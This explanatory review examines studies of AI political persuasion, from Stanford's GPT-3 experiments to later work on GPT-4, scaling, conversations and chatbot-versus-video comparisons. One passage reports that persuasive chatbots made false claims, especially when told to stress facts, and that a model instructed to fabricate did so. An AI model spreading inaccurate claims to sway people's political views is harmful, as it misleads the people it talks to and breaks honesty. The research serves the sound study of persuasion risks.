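| Used facts and evidence | 0.40 (0.07 to 0.74) |
| Logical | 0.38 (0.03 to 0.72) |
| Less angry | 0.28 (0.12 to 0.47) |
| Unique | −0.60 (−1.01 to −0.24) |
| Original | −0.72 (−1.21 to −0.35) |

A positive figure favors the model, and the negative ones favor the lay writers, whose messages made the author seem more unique and original. Readers who had that impression tended to be more supportive of the policy afterward. On this reading, the two kinds of message were about equally persuasive for partly different reasons, with the model gaining from facts and calm and the lay writers from originality.

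The five figures add up to −0.26, close to the small overall difference between the model and the lay writers, but this is probably a coincidence. Adding them counts some of the same effect twice, because a reader who thinks an author used a lot of evidence will usually think the author logical too. The two sets of results also don't fully match. "Unique" was not significant after the correction for multiple tests, and the article does not explain why "original" appears here in place of story-telling, the trait with the largest gap.

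The bigger problem is that the researchers randomly assigned people to messages but not to impressions of the author. Some readers may have found the author logical because they had already come to support the policy. This is quite likely, since participants rated the author after giving their final support scores. Trusting people may also both think well of authors and agree with them readily. In either case, b would be positive and the analysis would report an indirect effect, even if seeming logical persuaded no one.

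Bai and colleagues urge caution about these results for this reason, and write that persuasion "was associated with" the impressions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr give the same warning about their own study, in which they measured people's counterarguments and anger only after the attitude question.

The rating questions asked readers what the author was like, not what had changed their minds, and the open question in Study 2 also asked them to describe the author. The researchers drew the link between these descriptions and persuasion from statistics rather than from readers' own explanations. In Stanford's less careful account from November 2025, Walsh writes that participants "consistently suggested" that the power of the human appeals came from narrative and personal experience, and that people considered the AI appeals persuasive because of their logic and facts.

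A better test would randomly vary the style itself. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* reports such an experiment with 3,231 people in Britain and the United States. The researchers varied whether a reply to someone's political opinion used evidence or emotion, and whether its tone was respectful. Evidence and respect each made people more open to other views on the issue. This makes it more plausible that a factual, calm style helped GPT-3, although becoming more open to the other side is a smaller step than supporting a policy.

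## Do later studies and newer models give the same result?

No published study appears to have repeated the Stanford experiments exactly. The closest studies used different human writers, models or formats. Their results generally confirm that AI-written arguments can change people's views on policy, but are mixed on whether AI does this better than people.

### A meta-analysis that includes the Stanford results

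In December 2025, Hölbling and colleagues published a meta-analysis, which statistically combines earlier studies, of experiments comparing LLMs with human persuaders. They searched for work released up to May 22, 2025, screened 112 records and kept seven studies. These gave 12 estimates from 17,422 participants. Because the studies used different scales, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g:

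g = J × (LLM average − human average) / standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how widely participants' answers vary, and J corrects for small samples and is almost exactly 1 with hundreds of people. A positive g means the LLM was more persuasive.

The combined g was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If answers on a 0-to-100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, for example, the LLMs' average advantage is half a point and the interval runs from about −1.2 to 2.3 points. The average is close to zero, but 2.3 points would be a big advantage for messages that move readers by only 2 to 4 points.

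The results also varied a lot. About 76% of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular setting.

Two of the 12 estimates in the meta-analysis come from the Stanford experiments on the smoking ban and the assault weapons ban, so it does not independently confirm the Stanford result. Hölbling and colleagues classify only these two as fixed messages about politics, and the other four political estimates come from conversations with chatbots. Nearly half of the meta-analysis's participants come from a single project that compared chatbots with videos. *AutoSynthesis* (2026), a system that automates meta-analysis, also included all three Stanford experiments.

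Two more of the 12 estimates, for pro-vaccination messages written by GPT-3, measure how effective readers thought the messages were, not whether they changed anyone's mind. The same limitation applies to a newer comparison of texts, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), in which readers rated the persuasiveness of LLM-written donation appeals at 5.09 on average and human-written ones at 4.84.

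Hölbling and colleagues also record the messages in both Stanford studies as shorter than 200 words. Messages in Study 1 did average under 200 words, but both kinds of message in Study 2 averaged more than 240. The mistake probably doesn't matter much, since message length was not one of the factors they used to explain the differences between studies.

They did include the language model as a factor, but the results don't show whether newer models are more persuasive. When they considered only the model, the GPT-3 family did slightly worse against humans than the GPT-4 family, though not significantly. When they also adjusted for topic and format, the GPT-3 family did significantly better. They warn that this second analysis may be overfitted, which is likely because it fits six coefficients to only 12 data points.

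### Political consultants instead of lay writers

Bai and colleagues acknowledged that experts might write more persuasive messages than an LLM. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, tested this with GPT-4 in late 2023. They recruited eight American political consultants and gave them nearly the same instruction as the Stanford writers, with a limit of 200 words.

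The consultants wrote three messages for and three against each of three claims: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration. GPT-4 argued the same six positions. In some conditions the researchers told it to adopt the language and beliefs of a Democrat or a Republican, but overall this gave the model no significant advantage, even with readers from the matching party.

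The 4,955 participants were about half Democrats and half Republicans. Each person in a message group read one text on each issue, all by the same kind of author and all either "for" or "against". A control group read nothing. Everyone then answered four questions about each issue. Unlike in the Stanford studies, nobody answered them beforehand.

Without role-play, GPT-4 was more persuasive than the consultants by 3.01 points when arguing for the claims (p = 0.006) and by 2.35 points when arguing against them (p = 0.032). The advantage was mostly on one side of politics:

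| Position argued | Political side | GPT-4 minus consultants, in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine mandates are not a good response | Right | +6.27 | < 0.001 |
| US elections are rigged | Right | +4.14 | 0.002 |
| Deportations are a good solution | Right | +3.39 | 0.02 |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | Left | +1.49 | 0.354 |
| US elections are not rigged | Left | +0.86 | 0.406 |
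| Deportations are not a good solution | Left | −0.07 | 0.948 |

All eight consultants were Democrats. Their right-leaning messages were about as long as their left-leaning ones, so they didn't obviously make less effort, but they may have been bad at arguing for things they didn't believe. The left-leaning messages are therefore the fairer test, and on those GPT-4 roughly matched the consultants. The consultants are still a harder benchmark than the Stanford one, but they normally work in teams, sometimes for weeks, and may rarely write messages of eight to 12 sentences.

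Hackenburg and colleagues also asked participants who had probably written the messages. An AI language model was the most common answer for both sources, chosen by 22% of people who read GPT-4's messages and 25% of those who read the consultants'. Only about 5% of either group had suspected AI in the Stanford study a year earlier, but the later participants were no better at telling AI messages from human ones.

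### Do larger models write more persuasive messages?

In November 2023, Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4 the smoking-ban prompt from Study 1 and found that the language of its messages was very similar to GPT-3's. They therefore predicted that the effects "will likely persist" with GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

This comparison looked at wording and didn't test persuasion. It's a weak basis for a forecast because, in the researchers' own data, the lay writers and GPT-3 wrote quite differently but their messages had similar effects.

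Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) ran a much better test in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*. In April and May 2024, they asked 25,982 Americans for their opinion on one of ten policy positions, such as abolishing the electoral college or tightening border restrictions. Most first read a message of about 200 words written by one of 24 language models. The models ranged from one with 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, then among the most capable available.

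A message from a model of average size moved opinions by 5.77 points (interval 4.07 to 7.48) compared with no message. Larger models did better, according to this relationship:

extra effect = 1.26 × ln(size of larger model / size of smaller model)

Doubling a model's size therefore adds about 0.9 points, and making it ten times larger adds about 2.9. The returns diminish because each further gain of 2.9 points requires another tenfold increase. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters takes 63 billion more, but getting the same gain again means going to 700 billion, which takes another 630 billion.

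A gain of 2.9 points is about half the average effect of 5.77, so the formula alone doesn't imply that persuasion is about to level off. The better evidence for a ceiling is that larger models seem to have been more persuasive because their messages were more often coherent, on topic and on the correct side. After the researchers adjusted for a score based on these three criteria, a model's size no longer significantly predicted its persuasiveness. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had perfect scores, and neither was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open model with only 7 billion parameters. This explanation is tentative, since larger models may differ from smaller ones in other ways.

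None of the 24 models significantly outperformed the human-written messages, which Hackenburg and colleagues had taken from earlier research that found them persuasive. The Stanford forecast held up in that newer models' messages still changed opinions and did about as well as human ones. The 5.77 points don't show that models had improved since GPT-3, because the researchers used different issues and chose ones on which people were known to be persuadable.

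The same data are a reason for caution about the consultant study. Individual messages varied in persuasiveness with a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. If the variation was similar there, two equally good sets of three messages could easily differ by about 3 points through luck in which texts each side produced:

standard error from the choice of texts = 3.4 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 2.8

This may be too pessimistic, since weak models wrote some of the 720 messages, but it shows the advantage of having 50 messages per condition, as in Stanford's Studies 1 and 2.

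### Fixed messages and conversations

The Stanford participants could not ask GPT-3 questions or raise objections. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported three experiments in which 76,977 British adults each discussed politics with one of 19 models. The models argued for a total of 707 positions. The newest models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and a test version of Grok 3.

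Two of the experiments included a group that read a fixed message of 200 words instead. GPT-4o's message moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them by 2.94 points more. The corresponding figures for GPT-4.5 were 6.9 and 3.60. Conversations were therefore about half again as persuasive as fixed messages. (The paper gives GPT-4o's gain as 41%, but 2.94 is 48% of 6.1.)

The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, much longer than it takes to read 200 words, so their advantage may come partly from the amount of material rather than the chance to reply. The researchers found that models tended to be more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, and each extra claim was associated with a further 0.30 points.

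Not everyone has found that interaction helps. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues used GPT-4 and GPT-4o and found that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The British experiments were much larger, so they are better evidence about the average effect, but the advantage of conversation might still depend on the issue and on how the model uses the reader's replies.

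Hackenburg and colleagues also contacted participants a month later and found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. In OpenAI's own test of GPT-4o's voice, by contrast, almost none of the effect remained after a week.

The researchers used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the persuasive conversations, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence made it more persuasive, but only 62% of its claims were then rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

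The false claims may have been a side effect rather than the reason the models were persuasive. When the researchers told a version of Llama 3.1 to make up information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. A model producing as many facts as possible may run out of true ones that support its case. The Stanford article does not include an accuracy check of GPT-3's messages, so readers' impression that the author was well informed is not evidence that the messages were accurate.

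### Chatbots and campaign videos

Two reports by overlapping teams reached different conclusions about whether chatbots outperform ordinary political advertising. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, May 2025) found no consistent advantage for chatbots over videos of people making a political case. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, March 2026) found a clear advantage.

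| | 2025 report, Claude 3.5 | 2025 report, Claude 3.7 | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4 |
| Participants | 5,198 | 5,267 | 12,988, across two issues |
| Issues with a human video | College tuition for undocumented immigrants | Tuition, transgender restroom access, minimum wage | Tuition |
| Length of human video | 3 minutes | 30 to 60 seconds | 30 to 60 seconds |
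| Chatbot's words in a typical conversation | 258 | 281 | 614 |
| Result | No significant difference | Video slightly ahead on one measure, level on the other | Chatbots ahead |

In the 2026 report, the chatbots raised the share of people who supported the tuition policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, and the video raised it by 13.5. The report lists these effects as 0.203 and 0.135 "scale points", but the researchers had converted each answer on a five-point scale to 1 for any support and 0 for opposition or indifference. Because the effects are changes in the share of supporters, they can't be compared with the Stanford effects.

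The video's effect had barely changed since the earlier experiment with Claude 3.5, in which the chatbot and the video each raised support for the same policy by about 13 percentage points. The chatbots had become more effective, which Chen and colleagues attribute to more capable models.

That is plausible, but the conversations had changed too. The 2026 chatbots wrote about twice as much, and their instructions were different. In 2025, Chen and colleagues had based the prompts on training materials for door-to-door canvassers, with advice to listen, show compassion and build rapport. The 2026 chatbots received either a plain instruction to persuade or an instruction to use information. The British study had found that a prompt based on a similar canvassing technique made models less persuasive than a plain instruction did, so the 2026 chatbots may have improved partly because their prompts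 no longer included the canvassing advice.

The evidence for a second issue, the minimum wage, is weaker. A technical fault left the human video blank, so the researchers took an estimate from the 2025 report and adjusted it for differences between the samples. They also tested newer models in November 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but without a human video for comparison.

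The 2026 results also complicate the idea that AI persuades mainly by supplying facts. Telling the models to use information gave no overall advantage. It appeared to help the Claude models and Grok 4, but in the November experiment it reduced GPT-5's effect from 0.204 to 0.110. Facts and evidence may help some models more than others, or the prompt may have led GPT-5 to make less use of other methods that worked.

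Even the clear result on tuition is consistent with Stanford's finding that GPT-3 and lay writers were about equally persuasive. The Stanford experiments compared text with text, while a chatbot and a campaign video differ in much more than who produced the words. A chatbot's user reads several hundred words, types replies and gets answers to specific objections, while a viewer watches someone speak for a minute at most. A person answering questions in the same chat window might also have done better than the video.
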